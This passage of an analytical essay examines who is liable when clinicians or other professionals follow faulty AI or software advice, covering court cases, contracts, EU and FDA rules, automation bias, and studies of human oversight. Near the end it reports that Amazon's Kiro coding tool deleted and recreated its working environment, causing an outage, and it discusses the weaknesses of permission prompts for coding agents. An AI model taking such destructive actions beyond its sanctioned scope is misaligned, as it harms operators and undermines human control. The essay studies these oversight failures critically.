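2. The prescribing doctor knows the patient's history and can judge what those risks mean for her.
3. The maker may therefore address its warnings to the doctor, and an adequate warning to the doctor fulfils its duty to the patient.
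4. The doctor must tell the patient what she needs to know. If he does not, she can sue him for malpractice or for treating her without informed consent.

The learned intermediary doctrine doesn't protect a maker that gave the doctor an inadequate warning. It covers only failures to warn, so it is no defense to a claim that the design was defective. It also doesn't protect a company whose chatbot advises patients directly, because no doctor stands between the company and the patient.

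When the advice goes to a doctor, Etkin and Joralemon think the learned intermediary doctrine may still protect the designer from claims of failure to warn, but they note that scholars doubt whether a doctor can act as an intermediary for a system whose reasoning she cannot see. Xu (2026), in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, calls the doctrine a categorical mismatch for opaque generative AI. Courts assumed that a doctor was better placed than the drug maker to judge a risk in the individual case. Xu argues that when a language model fluently invents evidence, the doctor is worse placed than the designer to detect the failure.

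Xu illustrates this with an invented patient who is 82, weighs 58 kilograms and has poor kidney function. A hospital's language model recommends 5 milligrams of the blood thinner apixaban twice a day and cites a guideline that doesn't exist. The drug's label calls for half that dose for patients who meet two of three criteria, and this patient meets all three. A busy doctor approves the higher dose, and the patient bleeds severely.

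The example is too weak to support Xu's argument. The doctor could not see how the model had produced its answer, but she could have compared three numbers in the patient's record with three numbers on the drug's label. Xu's argument applies better to a risk score that a doctor cannot check against anything, or to a hospital that gives doctors no time even to read the label.

Xu proposes that a designer's share of liability should grow as human review becomes less meaningful, whatever the system's official classification. In another invented case, a clinic's chatbot rates patients' suicide risk. Staff review only the ratings above a threshold and accept 99 per cent of the "low-risk" ones. A clinician is nominally in charge, but Xu would consider treating the chatbot as if it had acted alone. A high acceptance rate is poor evidence by itself that review is not meaningful, since staff should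 accept nearly all the ratings of a very accurate system. The review threshold is better evidence, because patients wrongly rated low-risk never reach a reviewer.

Opacity also creates awkward incentives. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, compare two doctors who follow the same wrong advice, one who fully understands the system's faulty reasoning and one who cannot see it. They argue that the first is more accountable. That seems right as a judgement about blame, but if courts adopted it without qualification, a doctor would be legally safer using a system she did not understand, and a designer could shift liability to her by displaying an explanation she had no time to read. Courts could avoid this by also asking whether she should have used a system she could not check, and whether the explanation was useful in practice.

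### A weight-loss program and a fatal prescription

Few disputes about wrong advice from medical software lead to published opinions. The New Jersey Appellate Division's *Skounakis v. Sotillo* (2018) is one of the few in which a patient's family sued both the doctor and the designer of the program the doctor had followed.

Melissa Sotillo, a doctor certified in obstetrics and gynaecology, treated Michelle Skounakis for weight loss with a program designed by Dr. G's Franchising Companies. Skounakis had already taken phendimetrazine and other drugs. When her weight loss stalled after almost six months, Sotillo followed the program and prescribed the thyroid drug Cytomel. Within fifteen days, Skounakis died of a blocked coronary artery.

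Her husband's medical expert, the cardiologist Bruce Decter, blamed the combination of the two drugs. He said that Sotillo had not taken a full history or examined the patient properly, and that she had crossed two documented limits. Skounakis's body mass index was below the 30 that the consent form required, and Cytomel carried a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label, that large doses taken for weight loss could be life-threatening. Decter also blamed the designer for including the combination, whose dangers he said were well known.

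The trial court excluded Decter's opinions, partly because he was not a software expert, and the case then failed for lack of expert evidence. The appeal judges reversed this in March 2018. They reasoned that Decter did not need to explain the code, because his complaint was that the program endorsed a dangerous combination of drugs, which a doctor could judge. Decter could also testify that the designer's negligence had contributed to the death, because Sotillo's prescriptions had followed the program.

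If other courts follow this reasoning, patients will find it easier to sue designers. A family can challenge a program's advice with a medical expert, without first obtaining secret code or paying someone to analyse it. The same approach could work for an opaque AI system if its advice was plainly bad medicine. It would help much less with a risk score, because a single wrong prediction does not show that the system was badly made.

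The judges sent the claims against both defendants to trial without deciding whether either had been negligent. Their opinion is not binding in other cases. Yoon and colleagues interpret the appeal as shifting responsibility towards the doctor as a learned intermediary, but the judges did not mention that doctrine, and they also revived the claim against the designer. Weiss (2018), a lawyer who wrote about the ruling at the time, thought the case interested outsiders because of the claim against the software supplier.

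### A start time that changed

*Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), decided by the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, concerned software that carried out a doctor's order instead of advising her. The case is still relevant to decision support because the doctor relied on what the screen displayed and the designer argued that she should have checked.

On 5 April 2016 the surgeon Alexandra Booth removed the gall bladder of Michael Taylor, a 25-year-old with sleep apnoea, at a hospital in Virginia. She wanted a sensor to monitor his blood oxygen continuously overnight and sound an alarm if it fell. At 4:34 p.m. she entered the order in Cerner's software and chose "daily" and "once" from two menus. She did not know that "once" moved the start to 10 a.m. the next day, a default the hospital had chosen to suit its pharmacy. The order screen still showed 4:34 p.m.,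 and the hospital could not change that part of the program.

The correct start time did appear on a second screen, at the end of a list of 30 orders. Booth would have had to scroll to see it, but the software let her sign all 30 together without scrolling. At about 10:30 the next morning she found Taylor unresponsive. He had suffered brain damage and can no longer walk or wash without help. Both sides agreed that continuous monitoring would have prevented the injury.

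The failures that the parties and judges discussed involved all three of the usual candidates for blame:

| Party | Alleged failure |
|---|---|
| Cerner, the designer | Displayed a start time that no longer applied, and let doctors sign orders unseen |
| The hospital | Set the 10 a.m. default and did not train doctors to use the software properly |
| Booth, the surgeon | Missed the correct time on the list before signing |
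| The hospital's nurses | Did not check Taylor's vital signs at about 9 a.m., as hospital guidance required |

Taylor's grandmother, Ruby Lowe, settled with the hospital and Booth's employer, and sued Cerner for $50 million, alleging negligent design and failure to warn. In 2020 a district judge dismissed her case without a trial. Yeary (2020) explains in a commentary on the ruling that Cerner had sold a "framework" for the buyer to configure, and that the hospital had used it for six years before the accident.

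Two of the three appeal judges disagreed in November 2022. They held that a jury could find the misleading display and the group signature defective, and that both were Cerner's features, regardless of what the hospital had configured. The software's government safety certification did not rule out a defect, because under Virginia law Lowe could also rely on industry standards or on what users reasonably expect. Her experts had cited published standards for usable health records, and Booth had worked with a competitor's program that didn't change start times like this.

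The majority also rejected the argument that Lowe had to rule out everybody else's mistakes. Under Virginia law, an injury can have several legal causes, and each negligent party is liable for it. To avoid liability on the ground that someone else was solely to blame, Cerner would have to prove that it had not contributed to the injury "in the slightest degree". So a designer in Virginia cannot defend itself merely by showing that the professional should have checked.

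On the duty to warn, the judges relied on a 2009 complaint from a doctor at another hospital, who reported that the software had moved a medicine's start to the next day. Cerner responded by displaying the start time at that hospital in a brighter colour. The majority thought this was enough to show that Cerner knew of the danger, though the complaint mentioned no injury. They also held that Cerner had a duty to warn Booth as a user, not only the hospital that had bought the software.

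Judge Wilkinson dissented. He thought Lowe had sued Cerner because it had "a deep pocket", after a settlement within Virginia's limits on malpractice awards. Staff had placed orders for six years without a similar accident, the correct time was on the screen, and the nurses might have ignored even a correct order. He also feared that such suits would deter companies from making products that help patients.

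His point about the settlement is a reminder that plaintiffs choose defendants partly by who can pay. If the law limits what a doctor or hospital owes, a patient with very expensive injuries has more reason to sue the designer, however the blame is divided. But six years without a reported problem at one hospital is weak evidence about a product with many customers, and another customer had already reported a problem to Cerner. The argument about the nurses is stronger, because if they would also have failed to act on an order with the right start time, the display did not cause the injury.

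The appeal court left these questions for a trial. It had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Lowe, and it did not decide whether her experts' testimony was admissible or whether the hospital was a knowledgeable enough buyer that it should have protected its own staff. Like the New Jersey opinion, the ruling does not bind later courts.

### Contracts that move the cost

A court's division of liability may not determine who finally pays, because designers and hospitals can redistribute the cost by contract. Under a "hold harmless" clause, the buyer agrees not to hold the designer responsible for certain losses, and may also promise to reimburse the designer for claims by others. Suppose a court orders a designer to pay $600,000 and a hospital $400,000 for the same injury. If the hospital has promised to reimburse the designer, the hospital pays the full $1 million. The patient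 can still sue both, because the patient never signed the contract.

In March 2009 Ross Koppel, a University of Pennsylvania researcher who later testified for Lowe, and the software designer David Kreda criticised these clauses in the medical journal JAMA. According to a Penn Medicine press release, they wrote that suppliers of health software were virtually "liability-free", even when hospitals had followed the instructions carefully. The suppliers argued that they did not practise medicine and that clinicians, as learned intermediaries, should notice errors. They were using a doctrine about who should receive a warning to justify making customers pay for designers' mistakes.

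Koppel and Kreda described software that confused kilograms with pounds when calculating doses by weight, and software that wrongly removed warnings about fatal allergies. In another case, a trauma team noticed that a program was miscalculating the pressure inside patients' skulls. If the team had missed the error, the hospital would have been responsible for the harm. Koppel and Kreda did not want suppliers to pay for harm caused by users' misuse or by medical circumstances that nobody could have known in advance.

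They also objected that most contracts prohibited hospitals from openly disclosing problems with the software, even to other customers. This ban may do more damage than the shift in cost. In the earlier invented example, a $50,000 input check saved 500 hospitals $950,000 in its first year. Under a full hold-harmless clause, the hospitals get all of that saving and the designer gets none. The designer might still add the check to keep its customers, but they are less likely to demand it if they cannot hear about one another's accidents.

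Some of this criticism came from people within the industry. *Hold harmless clauses in health care IT contracts* (Aller and Weiner, 2011) reports that a task force of the American Medical Informatics Association called such clauses unethical. The record for the task force's paper, *Challenges in ethics, safety, best practices, and oversight regarding HIT vendors* (Goodman, Berner and colleagues), lists as authors not only Koppel but also people from GE Healthcare, Siemens and Cisco.

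Recent accounts suggest suppliers of AI still want similar protection. Medical Economics (2026) calls broad disclaimers standard and warns medical practices that in most states the physician remains responsible for any recommendation that reaches a patient. Foley & Lardner's *AI Contracts in Health Care* describes suppliers who present their AI as only a tool and try to disclaim liability for its use, while hospitals increasingly expect them to take responsibility for it. Morgan Lewis' *Terms and Conditions May Apply* (2026) advises clients to insist on strong indemnity clauses, in which the other party promises to cover certain losses.

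Most of this information comes from law firms that negotiate such contracts, and it is better evidence of what each side asks for than of what they sign. A large hospital group can probably get terms that a three-doctor practice cannot.

In one of these terms, suppliers may offer to cover only claims arising from "authorized" or "intended" uses, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*. A manual's statement that the program is unsuitable for certain patients then also determines who pays when a doctor overlooks it. A designer with such a contract has a financial reason to state many narrow limits, and little reason to have the program enforce them. A hospital could ask that the supplier be allowed to refuse coverage only when the software warned the user that she had crossed a limit.

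### The European Union's new rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, as Xu notes. American courts are still debating whether software counts as one. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Earlier products remain under the 1985 rules. The European Commission had also proposed a separate directive on liability for AI, but listed it for withdrawal in its 2025 work programme because it expected no agreement. The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and supply AI systems, and largely leaves compensation to other laws.

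An injured person must prove damage, a defect, and a causal link between them, but need not prove that the designer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's design, instructions, and reasonably foreseeable use. Under the directive's preamble, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration, and warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A designer who could have prevented a common mistake will therefore find it hard to rely on a warning in the manual.

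Two further changes deal with secret or complicated software. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the designer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the designer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, the court must presume what she has shown to be likely. The designer can try to rebut these presumptions.

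If such rules had governed the Panama accident, the families could have asked for Multidata's complaint files. The physicists' failure to check would not have reduced what the company owed the patients, because a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the maker's liability to the injured person. A contract with the hospital could not have limited the patients' claims either, though the company might have tried to recover the money from the hospital afterwards.

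A hospital can also become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control. Retraining a model on local patients' data might count as a substantial modification, but changing a default start time is presumably too minor. Xu raises a related question about hospitals that adapt a language model with their own prompts, documents or further training.

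The directive still leaves gaps. It covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. A man who spends months in jail after a false facial match could not use it to claim for the lost liberty alone. Designers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may limit that defence.

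A more basic problem is that statistical advice can harm a patient who has no legal claim against either the designer or the user. Suppose a designer truthfully discloses that its program misses one tumour in twenty, and no available system does better. A patient whose tumour it misses may be unable to show that the program was defective. If her doctor could not reasonably have noticed the error, she has no negligence claim against the doctor. Only insurance or a public compensation fund would then help her.

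Japan puts more emphasis on the doctor. In a December 2018 notice, its health ministry described AI programs as tools that support diagnosis and treatment, and said that the doctor makes the final decision and bears final responsibility for it. This follows from a law that allows only doctors to practise medicine. A designer may still be liable, but Japan's product liability law covers only movable goods, not a program supplied on its own. A patient harmed by such a program would have to prove somebody's negligence.

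### Jurors and defensive agreement

Supporters of professional liability hope it will make professionals check a system's advice more carefully. But a doctor who wants to avoid being sued may instead choose whichever decision looks safer in court, which depends partly on how jurors judge doctors who follow or reject a computer's advice.

Rowland, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2022), in *Digital health technology-specific risks for medical malpractice liability*, summarise an experiment in which 2,000 American adults judged simulated malpractice claims. They compare the results with predictions that the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen had made from existing law. In each of these situations the patient came to harm:

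| The AI's advice | The doctor | Scholars' prediction | Mock jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care, and correct | Rejected it | Liable | Liable |
| Non-standard care, and wrong | Followed it | Liable | Possibly not liable |
| Non-standard care, but correct | Rejected it | Not liable | Mixed |

Wherever the jurors departed from the predictions, they were more lenient toward the doctor who agreed with the AI or harsher toward the doctor who disagreed. Even a doctor who gave standard care was not clearly safe if she had rejected better advice. But real jurors hear experts, receive instructions from a judge and deliberate together, and most disputes never reach a jury. Opinions may also have changed since then, as people have become more used to AI and its mistakes.

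A simple calculation shows how such attitudes could affect a doctor's decisions. Say she believes that the advice is wrong with probability $p$, and that following wrong advice would do as much harm as rejecting right advice. The patient is then better off if she rejects it whenever $p$ is above one half. Let $f$ be the chance that she is held liable after following wrong advice, and $o$ the chance after overruling right advice. Rejecting the advice is legally safer for her only if

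$$p \times f > (1 - p) \times o, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{o}{f + o}$$

If a clinician is as likely to be held liable for overruling right advice as for following wrong advice, her interest and the patient's coincide. If she would be liable in 60 per cent of cases for overruling right advice but in only 20 per cent for following wrong advice, overruling is legally safer only when the advice has more than a 75 per cent chance of being wrong. She would then be safer following advice that she thinks has a 70 per cent chance of being wrong. If the two figures were reversed, the threshold would fall to 25 per cent, and she could be safer rejecting advice that is probably right. Raising both chances in the same proportion would not move the threshold, so harsher liability does not by itself correct the bias.

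The threat of liability could make a doctor check a decision-support system's advice more, provided that a practical check exists and courts give her credit for making it. A doctor who can show that she made a sound check has a good defence to a negligence claim, whatever she then decided. Without a practical check, the threat can only push her towards agreeing or disagreeing with the system.

The available evidence about behaviour is indirect. Accountability reduced errors in a flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, but the study did not test practising doctors. The mock consultations by Lawton and colleagues did not compare liability rules. Lawsuits over software may also be too rare to influence daily habits much. Rowland and colleagues cite one American provider whose malpractice claims related to electronic records rose from seven in 2010 to 22 a year in 2017 and 2018.

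Each alert that a doctor dismisses leaves a record that a patient's lawyer can use. Ridgely and Greenberg (2012), in *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability*, feared that programs with too many drug alerts would expose doctors to more liability without reducing medication errors. Fear of being sued also gives designers a reason to add more alerts, to avoid claims of failure to warn, and gives doctors a reason to obey some alerts they believe are wrong.

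Doctors may face more pressure to agree with AI systems as the systems improve. Etkin and Joralemon expect that courts may eventually treat a failure to consult available AI as malpractice. They advise doctors to document their reasons both when they accept a system's suggestion and when they reject it. In its guidance, the FSMB asks for a written reason only from a doctor who departs from the system's advice. That makes agreement the quicker choice on a busy day, and a doctor who wrongly agrees leaves less evidence of whether she checked.

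## What human oversight rules and AI companies expect of the user

Courts usually divide responsibility after an injury, but regulators and AI companies also make rules in advance about who must check a system's advice. Each rule makes assumptions about what the user understands, how much time she has, and what she can do if she disagrees. If those assumptions are wrong, patients will have little protection from the system's errors even if the designer follows every rule.

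### Software that is exempt because a doctor can review it

In the United States, such an assumption helps decide whether the FDA regulates a program at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision support out of the legal definition of a medical device. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, a program must meet four criteria to qualify:

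1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from sensors such as heart monitors.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. Its purpose is to support health professionals or give them recommendations. Software that advises patients or carers does not qualify.
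4. Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the designer does not intend her to rely primarily on it.

The fourth criterion roughly separates advice that a professional can check from advice that she can't. A doctor who sees that a program has matched her patient's diagnosis to a published guideline can read the guideline herself. The exemption also rewards designers for showing their reasoning. Mondaq's *Drawing The Device Line* (2026) describes companies that consider their software exempt because they display the underlying data and logic. It also describes competitors with similar software that keep this information secret and may end up selling a regulated device.

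But the criterion concerns what the designer intends, and doctors may behave differently. The FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need to test whether users can carry out the review. In one of its examples, the FDA would exempt a program that lists treatments for kidney failure, partly because the intended user should have enough time and training to understand the guidelines behind the list. Only the hospital can give the doctor that time, even if the designer states this expectation on the label.

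The FDA takes automation bias into account. It excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the advice. This covers emergencies better than ordinary overwork, because a decision that could wait until tomorrow is not time-critical, even if the doctor has only four minutes for it today.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA published new guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the first version with the 2022 guidance, which treated a program as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options, or if it calculated a patient's risk of a particular disease. The agency still holds that a specific output fails the third criterion, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option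 is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria.

The FDA has promised not to enforce its rules on some programs, such as one that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would enforce them if the same program predicted the risk for the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that nobody can tell from this how far ahead a program must predict to escape review. The agency can also start enforcing the rules whenever it likes, since it has only promised not to enforce them.

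The reasoning behind the exemption fits risk scores poorly, because a doctor can review a score's inputs and validation and still be unable to tell when the score is wrong.

The FDA also relaxed its expectations about disclosure. Gonzalez and Newberger thought the 2022 recommendations were almost impossible to meet. Designers may now summarise their method at a level of detail that suits the user, with the most relevant information first, so as not to overload her. This is sensible if few clinicians read long documentation, but a company with secrets to protect could also use a short summary to leave out unfavourable facts. The FDA's most useful recommendation is that the output itself include what is unknown about the patient, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. The doctor would then see this information when she needs it, but the guidance is not binding.

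Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise device companies, question whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety. The agency relaxed its policy without seeking public comment. In July, for a report that the law requires every two years, it asked the public how exempt software affects patients, including whether users rely on it too much. Mondaq reports that comments were due by 13 August, seven months after the policy change.

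Generative AI makes the boundary harder to draw, because one program can answer almost any question. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use it. The agency is considering evaluating them in a way similar to how doctors are evaluated for their credentials, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). It is also considering whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes advice to a patient any less directive, and it acknowledges that some users may not recognise wrong answers.

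Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals used the consultation to argue that developers should be responsible for such devices because they are best equipped to evaluate them. The AMA went further on 9 November. It will campaign for laws that protect doctors from liability when they decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Such laws would make it safer for doctors to disagree with a system, but unless legislators worded them carefully, they might also protect a doctor who rejected good advice without looking at the patient's record.

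### The overseer in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices and most software that identifies people from a distance by their faces. It calls the designer the "provider" and the organisation that uses the system the "deployer". Four of its articles matter most here, and they rest on rather different assumptions about users.

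| Article | Main duty | Assumed user |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | The designer reduces risks through design as far as technically feasible, then adds protective measures, then informs and trains | Someone who may misuse the system in foreseeable ways |
| 13 | The designer supplies clear instructions, including the system's accuracy and the circumstances that make it risky | Someone who reads the instructions and can apply them |
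| 14 | The designer builds the system so that people can oversee it effectively, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it | Someone who can resist a bias once she knows about it |
| 26 | The deploying organisation follows the instructions, monitors the system, and assigns oversight to competent, trained people with authority and support | An employee whose employer equips her for the task |

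Like the standard for medical devices, Article 9 gives safer design priority over informing users. Its assumption about users is the most realistic of the four. A designer who has complied with it should have removed many errors before anyone has to notice them.

Article 14 is weaker where it relies on users' awareness. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had spent 20 hours learning about the limits of language models, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. This part of the article would achieve little if a designer could satisfy it with a warning about automation bias. But the article also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a strict regulator could ask for evidence that users catch errors.

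For remote biometric identification, the Act also forbids anyone to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for the police and border authorities if they consider it disproportionate. Two officers who only compare the same two photographs still have no independent evidence, which they could get by checking an alibi.

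Article 26 comes closest to addressing working conditions, but it does not mention time. "Support" could include enough time to check, yet the same article lets deploying organisations organise their own resources. A hospital could appoint a trained doctor with full authority to reject the advice, then give her so many patients that she never uses that authority.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

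Gitau (2026) observes in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that the Act also leaves open who should answer for a wrong diagnosis that a doctor approved. The Act requires designers to monitor their systems after sale and keep them traceable, which helps investigators find out what happened, but it does not divide the blame among a doctor who looked too briefly, a developer whose model was overconfident and a hospital that introduced it without safeguards.

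### Oversight as a cover for weak systems

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies on how public authorities may use algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial systems without making them safe. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, and can blame that official if the algorithm goes wrong.

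Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public could then review the proposal before the agency adopted it.

His claim about human ability is too broad to cover all decision support. A physicist can use a calculator to catch a doubled radiation dose, and clinicians rejected the wrong label in three quarters of the electrocardiograms described earlier. But his remedy doesn't depend on that claim. If oversight works in some jobs and fails in others, whoever relies on it should have to show whether it works in the job at hand.

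*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), published in The BMJ, makes a similar case about medicine. The FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output. This moves responsibility for the systems' safety from developers to doctors, who become its final guarantors although they are already caring for patients at the limits of their time and attention.

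The article begins with a specialist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and finds what she judges to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the warning, the patient may undergo unnecessary and possibly harmful procedures. If she rejects it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. She may also be liable for a delayed cancer diagnosis if the tool was right.

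This example illustrates the pressure to agree better than it illustrates a doctor's inability to detect errors, because the doctor has examined the nodule herself and already disagrees with the tool. She lacks a safe and easy way to act on her judgement. A hospital could help by arranging a quick second opinion from a colleague who hasn't seen the tool's output. That would not help an emergency doctor who receives an unexplained risk score and has nothing to compare it with.

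### Conditions under which oversight can work

Sterz and colleagues (2024) reply to this kind of criticism in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* by setting out four conditions for an overseer, which Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. The overseer must be able to intervene (causal power), know enough to recognise and reduce the risk (epistemic access), be in control of her own conduct rather than exhausted or drunk (self-control), and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). The first two are of little use without enough time, which is not a separate condition.

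The conditions make it easier to see why oversight failed in the earlier cases, or would fail:

| Condition | Physicists in Panama | Patriot missile operators | Doctor with an unexplained risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Yes, they set the treatment time | A veto, for ten seconds | Yes, she can ignore the score |
| Epistemic access | Yes, through a hand calculation | Poor, because displays were confusing and often wrong | Only to the inputs and general performance |
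| Self-control | Doubtful after sixteen-hour days | Doubtful under fire | Depends on her workload |
| Fitting intentions | Yes, though they trusted the printout | No sign of a lack | Weaker if disagreeing is legally risky |

All three had formal authority to reject the advice. Policies tend to grant this authority because it costs almost nothing, whereas providing information and rest costs money.

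In workshops, Faas and colleagues gave domain experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers. That left under 15 seconds to read each answer, compare it with the sample solution and check the grade. Many tried to check them all anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to look for the system's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline grades. The workshops were about designing better interfaces, so they do not show how many errors each approach would catch.

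Users can concentrate on doubtful cases only if something identifies them. Gitau's example is the diagnosis of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, which requires that at least 10 per cent of the cells in a bone marrow sample be abnormal plasma cells. A model may give a cell only a 52 per cent chance of being a plasma cell, but the pathologist usually sees just the label "plasma cell". Gitau suggests that the program should decline to classify such cells and pass them to the pathologist. This would help when the model is uncertain but not when it is confidently wrong, and Gitau notes that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident.

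Experienced specialists also disagree about some of those cells, and they classify borderline plasma cells differently often enough to change a diagnosis. Nobody can blame an overseer for missing a mistake if her colleagues would disagree about whether it was an error.

A longer study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), followed eight tutors on a university statistics course where an AI assistant helped 159 students with their exercises. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week for a term and commented on the assistant's behaviour. The tutors found the task repetitive and could not see whether their comments made any difference. The researchers changed the interface in six ways. A filter for choosing conversations and a way to share examples with other tutors helped, but the tutors still doubted that their work mattered.

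The tutors read each conversation after the student had received the answer, so they could not stop an error from reaching that student. The lecturer wanted to test the quality of their comments before the team used them to update the assistant, which it did only once. The tutors therefore had knowledge and good intentions but hardly any causal power. Reviewing answers afterwards can still protect later students if somebody promptly uses the comments to correct the system.

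Faas and colleagues also draw on a distinction between two roles a person can have. In the first, the system can do nothing until she approves it. In the second, the system acts by default and she can correct or stop it. The researchers consider the first role no oversight at all if she approves everything as a matter of routine, although people usually regard it as the safer of the two.

### What AI companies ask of professionals

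Companies that sell general-purpose AI also rely on human oversight. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibited tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". They also prohibited automating high-stakes decisions in law, medicine and several other areas without human review. OpenAI's terms of use made users responsible for checking whether output was accurate and suitable before relying on it or sharing it.

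Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 was more specific about when the review must happen. A business that used its models to give consumers legal or medical advice had to have a qualified professional review the content or decision before it became final, and had to disclose that it used AI. Anthropic said these requirements applied to output that reaches consumers, not to dealings between businesses. A hospital that uses a model internally could therefore be exempt, even though its patients bear the consequences.

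These policies are better than Multidata's disclaimer in one respect. Multidata told users to validate every result, while the AI companies prohibit certain uses unless a professional takes part. But neither policy defined a sufficient review. A lawyer who reads a brief for two minutes and one who looks up every citation have both reviewed it. The company seldom sees which kind of review took place, and it doesn't control how much time the lawyer had.

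A product's design can do more than a policy to make checking easy. When OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for hospitals in January 2026, it said that answers would cite medical sources with their titles, journals and dates, so that clinicians could check them quickly. Such citations are more useful than a general warning because a doctor can open the cited study and see whether it supports the answer. But she is less likely to notice an important study that the program left out, and she may take a list of respectable journals as a sign that she needn't check.

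Developers of general-purpose systems have a fair argument for relying on professionals, since they cannot foresee every question a lawyer or doctor will ask. The argument is weaker for a product that a company designs and advertises for clinicians, because the company knows who the users are, what they will mostly ask and how busy they tend to be.

### Amazon's Kiro and "user error"

A dispute at Amazon shows how the idea of user error works when the same company designs a tool, deploys it and employs its users. On 20 February 2026 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption at its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in December 2025. Engineers had let the tool make changes, and it had deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. According to the newspaper, the engineers had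 not needed a second person's approval, which was normally required.

In a published reply, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and denied that AI was the cause. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to analyse their spending, in one region. Amazon argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

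Both accounts may be partly right, because excessive permissions may have made the deletion possible and the tool may have selected it. Amazon is right that broad permissions are dangerous with any tool. But an engineer who delegates a repair may not know that deletion is an option, whereas a person who deletes an environment by hand has to choose that command. Without the tool's logs, outsiders cannot tell what the engineer asked for or whether any request for approval appeared.

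"User error" is also an odd way to describe a problem with permissions that an organisation is supposed to control. Amazon seems to have seen the wider problem, because it responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems. This changes the conditions for every engineer instead of asking one to be more careful. The reviewer will help only if she can tell from the proposed change that it would delete something important.

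### What approval rates can show

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in a March 2026 engineering post that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of these requests. Users may have approved them without reading, but the approval rate alone does not show this.

The rate alone cannot show that. Let $h$ be the share of requests that would do harm, $f$ the share of harmless requests that users refuse, and $m$ the share of harmful ones that they miss. The approval rate is then

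$$A = (1-h)(1-f) + h \times m$$

Suppose that 1 request in 100 is harmful and that users refuse 6 per cent of the harmless ones, perhaps because they have changed their minds about the task. They then approve 93.1 per cent of all requests if they catch every harmful one, and 94.1 per cent if they catch none. A small change in users' habits could easily hide that difference of one percentage point.

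A high approval rate shows that most requests for approval change nothing. Users' attention is therefore likely to fade, as it does with drug alerts, and they have a reason to switch the requests off. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. The figures don't show whether they stepped in at the right moments.

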